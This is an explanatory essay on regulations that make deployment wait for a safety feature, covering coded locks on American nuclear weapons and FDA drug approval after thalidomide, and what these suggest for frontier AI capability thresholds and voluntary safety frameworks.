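# Rules that made deployment wait for a safety feature, and what they mean for frontier AI

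## What it means to make deployment wait for safety

Governments sometimes forbid anyone to sell, build or use a technology until it has a particular safety feature, or until someone has shown that it is safe. They have put such conditions on medicines, nuclear reactors, oil wells, airliners and laboratory experiments, and some AI developers now propose similar conditions for their own most capable systems. The history of these rules can help show whether deployment actually waits and whether the technology becomes safe.

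The reasoning behind these rules is close to the precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) describes as avoiding steps that create a risk of harm until they are proven safe. Sunstein shares the principle's moral and political goals but argues that other methods would serve them better. That disagreement is partly philosophical and partly about what happened in practice. Some of these rules held, some gave way before anyone had met the condition, and in several of the best-known cases deployment never had to wait.

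### Four kinds of rule

Rules that sound alike can have very different effects. Four kinds come up repeatedly, and two of them are *gates*, rules that forbid deployment until someone has met a stated safety condition.

- A gate on a specific safety device: in the 1970s, biologists could not begin certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had bred bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory.
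- A gate on proof of safety: a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its evidence.
- A *dated mandate*, under which every product made or certified after a given date must carry a safety feature: American regulators set a date after which all new cars had to protect passengers automatically, in practice with air bags.
- An ordered *retrofit*, meaning the addition of a safety feature to something already deployed: in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons that were already in Europe.

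The differences matter most when nobody produces the feature. A gate keeps the product off the market, so its maker loses money every month and has a strong reason to produce the feature or get the rule changed. Under a retrofit order, the weapon or machine keeps working without the feature, so the pressure to produce it has to come from somewhere else. A dated mandate lets cars built before the date stay on the road but works as a gate on new ones from that date on. If the technology does not exist by then, the regulator must either stop production or move the date. The first air bag proposal, in 1969, set a date of January 1972, but by the time the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the standard in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the date had moved to August 1975.

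The engineer and lawyer Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, similarly distinguished "screening", his word for gates, from "standard setting". Under screening, a company needs federal permission before it starts, while under standard setting it can carry on as it is until the federal government tells it how to do better. Huber observed that Congress mostly screens new hazards and sets standards for old ones, so an aircraft needs a licence while a car only has to meet standards.

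The choice between a gate and a standard determines who loses when the evidence is thin. In the 1980 benzene case, the Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety agency had to show a significant risk before it could limit exposure. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a new food additive just because the applicant has not proved it safe. Many products cannot be proved either safe or dangerous, and a gate keeps these out while a standard lets them in.

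### Forcing, checking, waiving and waiting

A rule may require a safety feature that does not yet exist. *Technology forcing* means setting a requirement that existing technology cannot meet, so that industry has to develop technology that can. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, distinguish two ways of doing this. A regulator can set a level of performance that no current product reaches, which leaves engineers free to find the cheapest way to reach it, or it can name an immature technology and require firms to perfect it, which commits every firm to the regulator's guess about what will work. The method has had successes. After American regulators banned chlorofluorocarbons from aerosol cans, manufacturers developed other propellants and new pump sprays that cost less than the systems they replaced. But if a regulator misjudges what an industry can invent,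 the resulting technology may be needlessly expensive or ineffective.

The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 show that such rules can have mixed results. Carmakers had to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from exhausts by 90 percent by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent by 1976. They fought the deadlines with some success. In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and it loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. But the industry had still introduced catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust gas, by the original 1975 deadline.

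A person or body, the *verifier*, has to decide whether the condition holds. The verifier may be an independent agency, the company that wants to deploy, or an official who is reluctant to delay deployment. It also needs a reliable way to measure. In 1971 the American air-bag regulators conceded that their specifications for crash-test dummies were inadequate. According to the Sixth Circuit, they promised not to fault a car for a failed test if differences between dummies could explain the result.

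A *waiver* lets deployment go ahead even though nobody has met the condition. Postponing a deadline has much the same effect. Gerard and Lave (2007) argue in *Experiments in technology forcing* that how regulators carry out a technology-forcing rule strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. They compare exhaust limits with air bag rules, which applied to the same carmakers in the same years. The exhaust limits had much better results. In earlier work, which Lee and colleagues summarise, they traced the difference to the power to grant delays. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed an act of Congress to postpone its target dates, while the highway safety agency could postpone its own standards, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting the highway agency.

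That contrast is slightly overstated. The 1970 law let the head of the EPA suspend the exhaust standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls this power a safety valve, and the agency held a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975 on whether to use it. Still, it was a much narrower power than a general one to postpone. Lee and colleagues also object that some systems need long joint work between carmakers and their suppliers, and that an explanation that looks only at the agencies treats the technology as a black box. Both accounts could be right, but a regulator who believed the first would make waivers hard to get, while one who believed the second would find out what engineers could build in the time available before setting a date.

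The *cost of delay* is what people lose while deployment waits, and it matters who bears it. Huber points out that when a product must pass a gate before sale, the applicant loses money, because its research spending earns nothing while its patents run down. For a company that faces a new standard, delay instead postpones expenses, and persistent litigation may let it avoid them permanently. Some products never reach the gate. If the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million, the maker will not apply, even if the pesticide is completely safe. Patients also lose when a uniquely useful drug reaches them years after it has reached patients abroad.

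Huber's sharpest point is that legislators risk little politically by imposing a gate, because most of the people who lose from it do not know they have lost. Huber was arguing against regulation, and the pesticide figures illustrate a mechanism without measuring how often it operates. The people who benefit are also hard to identify, since nobody can name the passenger whom a safety feature saved. Huber concedes as much in admitting that governments regulate early because they do not want to count bodies later.

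### Four tests

The same four tests apply to every case:

1. Did deployment wait?
2. Did the safety feature arrive?
3. Did it work in real use?
4. Was the harm avoided worth the cost of delay?

The first two tests are separate, because deployment can wait decades for a feature that never comes, and a feature can arrive long after a waiver has let everything through. If a rule requires proof of safety, the evidence takes the place of the feature. The second test also raises a question of cause, because industry might have developed the feature without any rule. Lee and colleagues approach this by counting successful patents in emission control and car safety from 1970 to 1998 and testing whether the counts followed the strictness of regulation. Patents are a fair measure of inventive effort, but finding out whether anyone was safer requires records of accidents and of what users did with the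 device. The fourth test usually allows only a rough answer, since it depends on how many people would have come to harm without the rule.

An invented example shows how a rule can pass one test and fail another. Suppose battery-powered ferries could replace a dangerous coast road, on which six would-be passengers die each year. The ferries have a danger of their own: about once in ten years a battery fire kills ten people, an average of one death a year. The transport ministry forbids them to carry passengers until they have an automatic fire suppressor. No such suppressor exists, and developing one takes two years. When the crew leaves it switched on, it prevents 80 percent of the deaths from fire. Leaving money aside, these are the expected deaths over 22 years:

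| What happens | On the road | In ferry fires | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule and no suppressor | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Ferries wait two years; crews leave the suppressor on | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Ferries wait two years; crews switch it off on three sailings in four | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| A waiver lets ferries sail at once; the suppressor comes two years later and crews leave it on | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If the crews cooperate, the rule passes all four tests and saves six lives. If false alarms lead the crews to switch the suppressor off, the rule still passes the first two tests, because the ferries waited and the device arrived. But it fails the third test and, as a result, the fourth, since six more people die than if the ministry had done nothing.

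The waiver fails the first test outright but has the best result, provided the ferry companies finish the suppressor while their boats are already earning money. If the waiver removes their reason to finish it, the total goes back to 22. Much of the argument over real gates is about whether companies would finish a safety feature after they had been allowed to deploy without it.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

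The AI debate uses its own terms for these ideas. A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a *safeguard* is a technical or organisational measure that limits the harm a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a policy or law requires stated safeguards. Developers often write such thresholds into what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, then the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

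These ideas have become urgent because the people who build the models now say publicly that capability could advance faster than safety. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is overtaking people in one domain after another and that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned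 AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The Canadian education writer Downes (2026) doubted that such proposals would bind. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, he read OpenAI's text as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Proposals for a government licence go back at least to *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approval regulation of frontier AI, and Huber's pattern would lead one to expect a licence for a new hazard. Much of what exists is weaker than a licence. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but many of the measures in them are voluntary. The commitments in the White House accord that six American companies signed in September 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*, are also voluntary. Under a voluntary gate,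 the company that has to meet the condition can often verify its own compliance and grant itself a waiver.

### The choice of cases

The historical cases differ in who had to supply the safety feature and who could waive the rule, and both differences bear directly on AI. Government weapons laboratories developed the coded locks, while drug companies pay for their own trials and biologists had to breed the weakened bacteria themselves. California made new reactors depend on a method of waste disposal that only the federal government could approve, so companies that wanted to build reactors could not meet the condition themselves. Sometimes a regulator could waive the rule and sometimes a legislature could, as when Congress lifted its own deadline for cockpit alerts on two models of the Boeing 737 MAX. New Jersey's smart-gun law instead made the rule wait for the safety feature, since the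 duty on dealers would begin only once a manufacturer had brought such a gun to market.

These cases are not a random sample. Nearly all are American, and most became well known because something went wrong or people fought over them. They probably include few rules that worked quietly and few proposals that never became rules, so a count of successes and failures would be a poor guide to how often gates work in general. A few are included because people cite them as gates, although they were not. The coded locks went onto weapons already in the field, and the air-bag rule was a mandate with a set date.

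## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The warhead will not arm until someone enters the right code, as the defence policy website War on the Rocks explains. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the security researcher Bellovin (2004) lists whom the lock has to stop: enemy states, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or come under pressure, and America's own allies, who were the original worry.

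A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use and never at any other time. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, the US Air Force calls the first requirement "positive control" and the second "nuclear surety". A lock reduces the chance of an explosion that nobody ordered, but it can also prevent an ordered one if the code arrives late or not at all. Commanders who expected to fight after Soviet missiles had hit their headquarters took that danger very seriously.

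### Weapons that were already in Europe

In December 1957 NATO decided to keep stockpiles of American nuclear weapons in Europe for its members' forces. American law barred foreign governments from possessing these weapons, so American detachments kept custody of the warheads while allied crews operated the aircraft and missiles. The Defense Department assured Congress in 1958 that it would keep the nuclear components apart from the planes and missiles. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander nevertheless decided to put strike forces on alert with complete weapons on allied planes and missiles, and the change took effect that July.

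The Pentagon did not notify the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional watchdog for nuclear matters. A subcommittee under Chet Holifield saw the results when it toured the bases at the end of 1960. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), reproduces much of the report the subcommittee submitted early in 1961. The members doubted that the alert procedures were legal and accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. They recommended a permissive action link (PAL) on every weapon in NATO Europe.

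Holifield later explained the committee's alarm to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He said that American custody had become a token and that a group of officers might seize the weapons in a country with an unstable government. The physicist Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, had suggested an electronic device, with Americans holding the master control. The weapons laboratories started work on it soon after the tour.

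The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy then halted the dispersal of weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way. The Pentagon's official history supports a narrower version, in which Kennedy did not make the locks a condition for dispersal. In February 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, told him that it was holding back a dispersal plan that President Eisenhower had approved four days before leaving office. In May Kennedy let the plan go ahead for American forces and withheld only the additional weapons meant for allied forces. He wanted to see studies of NATO strategy before releasing those.

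The freeze ended in April 1962, when Kennedy approved about 1,000 more warheads for allied forces, beyond the roughly 500 already in place. The same order told the Atomic Energy Commission to produce locks at the earliest practicable date. Officials briefed the Joint Committee on May 1. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said in reply to a question from Holifield that the locks would not be installed before the weapons were deployed.

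Gilpatric's reason was that the United States had already encouraged its allies to acquire the aircraft and missiles, so refusing the warheads now would look like bad faith. He conceded that this was putting the cart before the horse. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the plan amounted to proliferation, but the committee did not ask for a delay. Kennedy attached other limits, including a ban on two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) aboard alert aircraft. The limits on alert aircraft were not firm. On October 25, during the Cuban missile crisis, he withdrew part of an earlier restriction on loading them.

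### Five options and a price

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160. It committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes both the order and the memorandum behind it, in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices on May 29. Wiesner named four things that a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

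1. To stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. To prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat.
4. To make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Existing precautions already met the first objective at least in part, and fully achieving the fourth required further development. Wiesner settled on the best equipment available without choosing among the objectives, admitted that it was imperfect, and asked how fast the Atomic Energy Commission could install it. He expected it to give "probably decisive" protection against deranged individuals and to deter troops from acting without orders. He left the legal question outside his review, although that question had prompted it.

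The commission estimated the cost and completion date of five programmes:

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Total cost | Estimated completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
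| III | All weapons for allied forces, including those British systems | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | Option III, plus American weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV, plus the American systems in Britain and naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth option, the widest and slowest. It was hardly technology forcing, because the laboratories already had development-quality hardware and could begin production soon. The main lock was an electro-mechanical device that accepted a numerical code. Some bombs could not be fitted with it quickly, so Wiesner proposed mechanical combination locks for them as a stopgap. He had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile whose small size posed a special problem.

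The government cannot have finished installing the locks in September 1962, as some accounts say. Even the smallest option would have taken until June 1963, and at the September 1962 session Holifield was still describing the money, by then $23.3 million, as a request. In June 1964 the White House was still writing the lock policy into its orders for new shipments. The August 1964 completion date was only an estimate, and the work appears to have run far past it. Bellovin reports that in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. That year, the army and air force of one of those two countries apparently confronted each other over American weapons, which is close to what Holifield had feared. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, the type Wiesner had meant as a stopgap.

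### Who would hold the code

The committee that had asked for the locks soon decided that Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that his members had wanted protection against saboteurs and coups in allied countries. They saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships and under sole American control, where a lock might only cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed. He said a hastily engineered device could in effect disarm American forces if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications. This fear was reasonable in 1962, as the subcommittee had found that one base's link to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

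Wiesner had dealt with part of this objection in advance. He thought the lock would not make the weapon itself less reliable and that the real difficulty was managing the codes. Any level of command could hold them. If the American officer who guarded the weapon held the code, the weapon would be as ready for use as before. The government could also return to the old arrangement in an emergency by releasing the codes to the field. General Maxwell Taylor likewise wrote that the designers needed to know which level of command would hold the code.

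Kennedy's order specified which weapons would get locks but not who would hold the codes. This mattered because a lock whose code is kept beside it may stop a thief but does not restrain the crew. Whether the president gained any control over his forces therefore depended on later decisions by the military, which had opposed the locks from the start. According to Bellovin, officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them and worried that the locks would make the weapons less reliable.

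The generals came to support the locks when they saw that they could place locked weapons close to the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. By February 1964 the United States had 60 percent more tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe than in 1961. Commitments to allies explain much of that growth, but the locks made it easier to accept. In June 1964, when the White House approved the next dispersal plan, President Johnson noted with concern how many weapons the planners meant to send abroad for allied forces.

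### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman, the long-range missile that stood in silos in the United States and numbered 1,000 by the late 1960s. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* postponed a decision on locks for the missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, told the former Minuteman launch officer Bruce Blair in January 2004 that he had personally seen to the locks and thought them essential.

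In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounts telling McNamara that the locks had been there but that everyone knew the combination. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had set them all to zero. McNamara was outraged and asked who had authorised it. Blair writes that in the early 1970s the checklist told him and his fellow officers to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero.

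In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that crews had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheels, which were to be set to 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist contains no step for entering anything else. An unlock code first appears in the checklist of March 1978, after SAC had replaced the panels in 1977 with ones that needed a code from higher authority. The Air Force showed Congress a picture of the new panel without mentioning the replacement.

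SAC's official history for 1977 is the best evidence, because SAC's own historians had no motive to help its critics. According to the passage Blair quotes, SAC had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre. So before 1977 the code was in the launch centre, and the crew had everything the lock required. Whether eight zeros on a panel count as a code is arguable, and perhaps the Air Force's denial rests on some such distinction, but it makes no difference to safety.

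Blair's story is weaker on SAC's motive for choosing zeros and on the cause of the change in 1977. He says SAC chose zeros to get round the safeguard because it worried much more about a lock blocking a wartime order than about an unauthorised launch. That fits everything else about SAC, but the manuals and the history he quotes do not give a reason for the zeros. His 2004 account puts the 1977 change directly after his own campaign, which included letters to the Air Force, approaches through Congress and an article on nuclear terrorism. The SAC history gives a more mundane explanation. SAC wanted to save money by using fewer missile crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other near nuclear weapons, and a real code from outside the bunker was meant to compensate.

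In a letter in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, Admiral Holland, a submariner, gives a similar reason for an earlier decision. As he understood it, the Air Force planned locks for the Minuteman because it was cutting launch crews from the four people used on the older Titan missile to two. Holland heard this secondhand, some years after the event. But in both accounts, the Air Force turned to locks when it wanted fewer people awake in the bunker.

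Even with the codes set to zeros, the missiles had some protection. Wiese writes that in the present system a launch needs votes from two separate crews, so two officers in one bunker cannot act on their own. Until 1977, however, no technical obstacle to a launch depended on someone outside the missile force. The bombers had a similar gap. Blair (2014) writes in *Mad Fiction* that bombs in storage had working locks, but crews set those locks to zero when they loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay.

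### The submarines' exemption

The Navy's missile submarines went without a comparable lock for much longer. Option V covered carrier aircraft in European waters but not the submarines' Polaris missiles. Twenty-five years later, the Navy was still resisting such locks on Polaris's successor, Trident.

Its main argument was that a submarine's crew already served as a lock. Holland writes that so many people had to take part in a launch that an unauthorised one was impossible. He complains that critics preferred mechanical interlocks to personal ones and undervalued the selection and training of crews. In the late 1980s, Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game on the survival of Polaris, made a further argument in The Submarine Review's *Discussions*. He wrote that if locks made Trident much less reliable, it would deter less, which would be bad for peace. He also objected that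 the critics gave no weight to the "special trust and confidence" that the country places in its officers.

Communications were the more practical worry. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) described the links between the president and the submarines as "few, fragile, and one-way". But it also said that a submarine whose links had failed would have to sit out the war, which undercuts the case against a lock. If a crew may fire only on an order from outside, the code can travel with the order. Wiesner had made the same point in 1962, arguing that a code could go wherever a launch order could, and that controlling the weapons at all required a way to send orders. The Minuteman force has worked this way since 1977. A lock disarms a submarine only if the Navy expects its crew to fire without an order, or if the order gets through and the code does not. The second was a real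 possibility, because one of the radio systems that reach submerged submarines carries about one bit a minute, by Bellovin's figure.

The exemption ended after the Cold War. In 1992 the federal Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission recommended a device that would make launching a submarine's missiles require a message from outside. The Navy had it fully in place by October 1, 1997, thirty-five years after Kennedy's order. Relying on outside messages also creates a risk. During the 1990s, Blair reports, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could have taken over a radio station that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order.

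### Accidents

A coded lock mainly keeps people from using a weapon without permission. Other devices have to stop it from exploding in a fire or a plane crash. A modern warhead keeps electrical energy away from its detonators behind a barrier that opens only for a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. It also has a weak part that fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barrier fails. Bellovin calls the barrier a safety system, as opposed to a security system.

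The need for such devices was at least as clear as the need for locks. Blair notes that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968. Thirty-two of the incidents were serious accidents, and most of the others were probably minor. In 1980 a dropped tool punctured a Titan missile's fuel tank near Damascus, Arkansas, and the explosion threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo without detonating it.

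Kennedy had set a schedule for the locks, but no president set one for these devices. The modern system entered the stockpile in 1977, and the weapons laboratories wanted the older weapons brought up to the same standard. That work competed with new weapons for the services' money. In December 1990, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told the House Armed Services Committee that only a little over half of the stockpile had the system. One of the panel's three members was John Foster, whom the Joint Committee had asked to look into locks thirty years earlier.

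Drell's panel was also uneasy about the W88, the newest Trident warhead. The Navy had built it with an ordinary high explosive, although a much less sensitive one was available and, because the weapon was new, would not have required a retrofit. The safer explosive is heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. Because the W88 contains the more sensitive explosive, official guidance on moving weapons by air has advised against flying it if possible.

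### A retrofit that the operators controlled

Kennedy's order required a retrofit of the weapons already in Europe. It was more like a mandate with a deadline for weapons that arrived later, although the deadline kept slipping. The freeze of 1961 and 1962 came closest to making deployment wait for locks, but it covered only additional weapons for allied forces and ended before any of them had a lock. The United States also never made the Minuteman or the submarines wait for locks.

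Making the Minuteman's deployment wait for locks might not have helped, because SAC could have met the condition by installing them and setting the codes to zero. McNamara could easily have missed this, since he believed the real locks were in use and never learned how the crews set them. A useful condition would have had to cover who held the code and have someone outside SAC check. In Europe the Joint Committee had done some of that checking by visiting the bases, but for the Minuteman, SAC in practice checked itself.

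The job of Strategic Air Command (SAC) was to make sure its missiles would launch within minutes of an order, and it saw a working lock as one more thing that could go wrong. It did not have to refuse the lock, because it could install one and leave it open. SAC started to use the lock properly when doing so let it run the force with fewer people, much as the generals in Europe had accepted locks once these let them move weapons forward.

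It is hard to say how much the locks improved safety. Nobody has ever set off an American nuclear weapon without authority, but that was also true in the years when the codes were set to zeros. The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of the technology in 1971, preferring to rely on people who watched other people, and it had no unauthorised detonation either. The case for the locks therefore rests on what might have happened without them, such as the stand-off in Greece or Turkey ending differently. $23.4 million was a small price for that protection, and because the weapons were deployed before the locks were fitted, there was almost no delay. The larger drawback was that the weapons stood ready for years without a working lock, about fifteen years for the Minuteman.

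## Drug approval in the United States

To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It does not have to add a safety device to the drug. The company pays for the evidence and the FDA judges it, and some proposals for licensing frontier AI models copy this arrangement. Unlike Strategic Air Command, drug makers have faced an outside verifier since 1938. The FDA's powers and the amount of proof it requires have changed several times since then.

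### Sixty days to object

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made manufacturers submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the FDA had sixty days to reject a drug, and that approval was automatic if it did nothing in that time. The manufacturer did not have to show that the drug worked.

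The law also left tests on people largely to the manufacturers. According to Clarke's *50 Years*, an FDA article on the history of drug law, companies routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients. A drug could therefore reach many people before the FDA had ruled on it.

Both weaknesses mattered in the case of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when an American company applied to sell it under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer the FDA had recently hired. Kelsey thought the safety data were incomplete, and much of the evidence was anecdotal. She kept asking for better data and refused to approve the drug despite pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to connect thalidomide with severe birth defects. The drug had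 left thousands of children in Europe with missing or shortened limbs.

Because the law required the company to show that the drug was safe, Kelsey only had to see that it had not done so, and did not have to foresee the birth defects.

The old drug law kept thalidomide off the American market, although the drug prompted a stronger law and people often cite it to show why one was needed. That outcome depended on one stubborn reviewer, and a less persistent one could have let the sixty days run out. The old law failed at the testing stage. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company had already distributed thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, and some of them were treating pregnant women. The FDA had to run a nationwide campaign to recover the supplies. The agency links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants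 in the United States.

### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. His concerns were high prices and extravagant advertising, and few people in Congress paid attention. After the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, he reintroduced his bill with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed it unanimously on October 2, 1962, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments made these main changes:

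- A company could not sell a new drug until the FDA had actively approved it. The agency had 180 days to evaluate an application, and a missed deadline no longer meant approval.
- The company had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies by qualified experts.
- Before testing a drug on people, the company had to give the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the human ones. The people in the tests had to give informed consent.
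- The company had to report serious side effects after the drug went on sale.
- The FDA had to go back over the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and evaluate whether they worked.

Two of these changes directly addressed what had gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with thalidomide. The testing plan closed the route by which 1,200 doctors had received the drug. Active approval meant that the country no longer relied on a reviewer to object in time. It also changed who suffered when the FDA was slow, because after 1962 an overworked agency kept drugs off the market instead of letting them through.

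The requirement to prove effectiveness addressed Kefauver's older complaint that companies misled patients about what their products could do. It had much less to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. Proving effectiveness was also the expensive part, because a company can learn a fair amount about a drug's dangers from animals and small groups of people, but usually needs a large controlled trial to find out whether the drug works.

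### From the first human test to sale

The 1962 law still provides the outline of the process. A typical drug goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the compound in animals and files an investigational new drug application, with the results and a plan for human tests. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which stops the tests from going ahead.
2. In phase 1, a small number of people take the drug, mainly so that researchers can learn about safety and dosage.
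3. In phase 2, patients with the disease take it, and researchers look for early signs that it works. By the end of this phase the company should have discussed with the FDA what evidence it will need for approval.
4. The company runs one or more *pivotal trials*, the controlled studies on which the decision will mostly rest.
5. The company applies for approval. FDA staff examine the data and decide whether the drug is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the use described on the label.

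The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that a good trial has to separate a drug's effect from other causes of apparent improvement. Some patients recover without treatment, some feel better because they expect to, and doctors who hope for an improvement may see one that isn't there. Researchers therefore compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment, assign patients at random and, where they can, keep everyone from knowing who received what. They also choose in advance the outcome that will count. The FDA does not have to accept a statistically clear effect if it is too small to matter to patients.

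No drug is completely safe, so the FDA cannot require drugs to be harmless. It accepts more risk from a drug with a large, well-established benefit than from one with a small or doubtful benefit. This standard is more flexible than a requirement for a particular device, but harder for outsiders to check, because reasonable experts can disagree about whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

Most drug candidates fail before reaching the market. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in the 1950s, one in three drugs that entered clinical tests reached the market. Of the investigational plans that 15 large firms filed between 1963 and 1967, only 7.1 percent had led to an approved new drug by April 1974. Some of the rest were probably still in development, but the odds had clearly worsened.

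### The fall in new drugs

The number of new medicines fell sharply after 1962. The figures that Grabowski and colleagues report count new chemical entities, meaning compounds that nobody had sold in the United States before:

| Years | New chemical entities | Average per year | Their share of prescription drug sales at the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 47 | 20.0% |
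| 1962–1966 | 93 | 19 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 15 | 5.5% |

Over roughly the same years, the cost of developing one such drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million by one industry estimate.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the fall entirely on the new law, because far fewer new drugs appeared after 1962 than his statistical model predicted would have appeared without it. The model assumed that the supply of new drugs follows demand after a delay, with demand measured by factors such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962.

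That last step is the weak one, because the model contains nothing about the supply of scientific ideas or companies' willingness to take risks, so any change in either after 1962 counts as an effect of regulation. Several things may have changed. Alexander Schmidt, a later FDA commissioner, argued that the 1950s had used up the easier discoveries. An Eli Lilly scientist pointed out that better methods for detecting toxic effects had made testing more expensive, and that companies would have adopted them anyway to protect themselves. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers away from untried drugs, and would have done so "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

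The FDA had at first argued that the decline hardly mattered because the number of really important new drugs had stayed about the same, but the evidence was mostly against this. Most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did at least one of the FDA's own rankings, and the new drugs' share of sales fell along with their number. Peltzman also found that hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association's drug council had rated fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective, both before and after 1962. If these ratings were right, the law had few ineffective drugs to keep out. But Congress had required controlled trials to avoid relying on unsystematic opinion about what worked, and the ratings may have had some of the same weakness.

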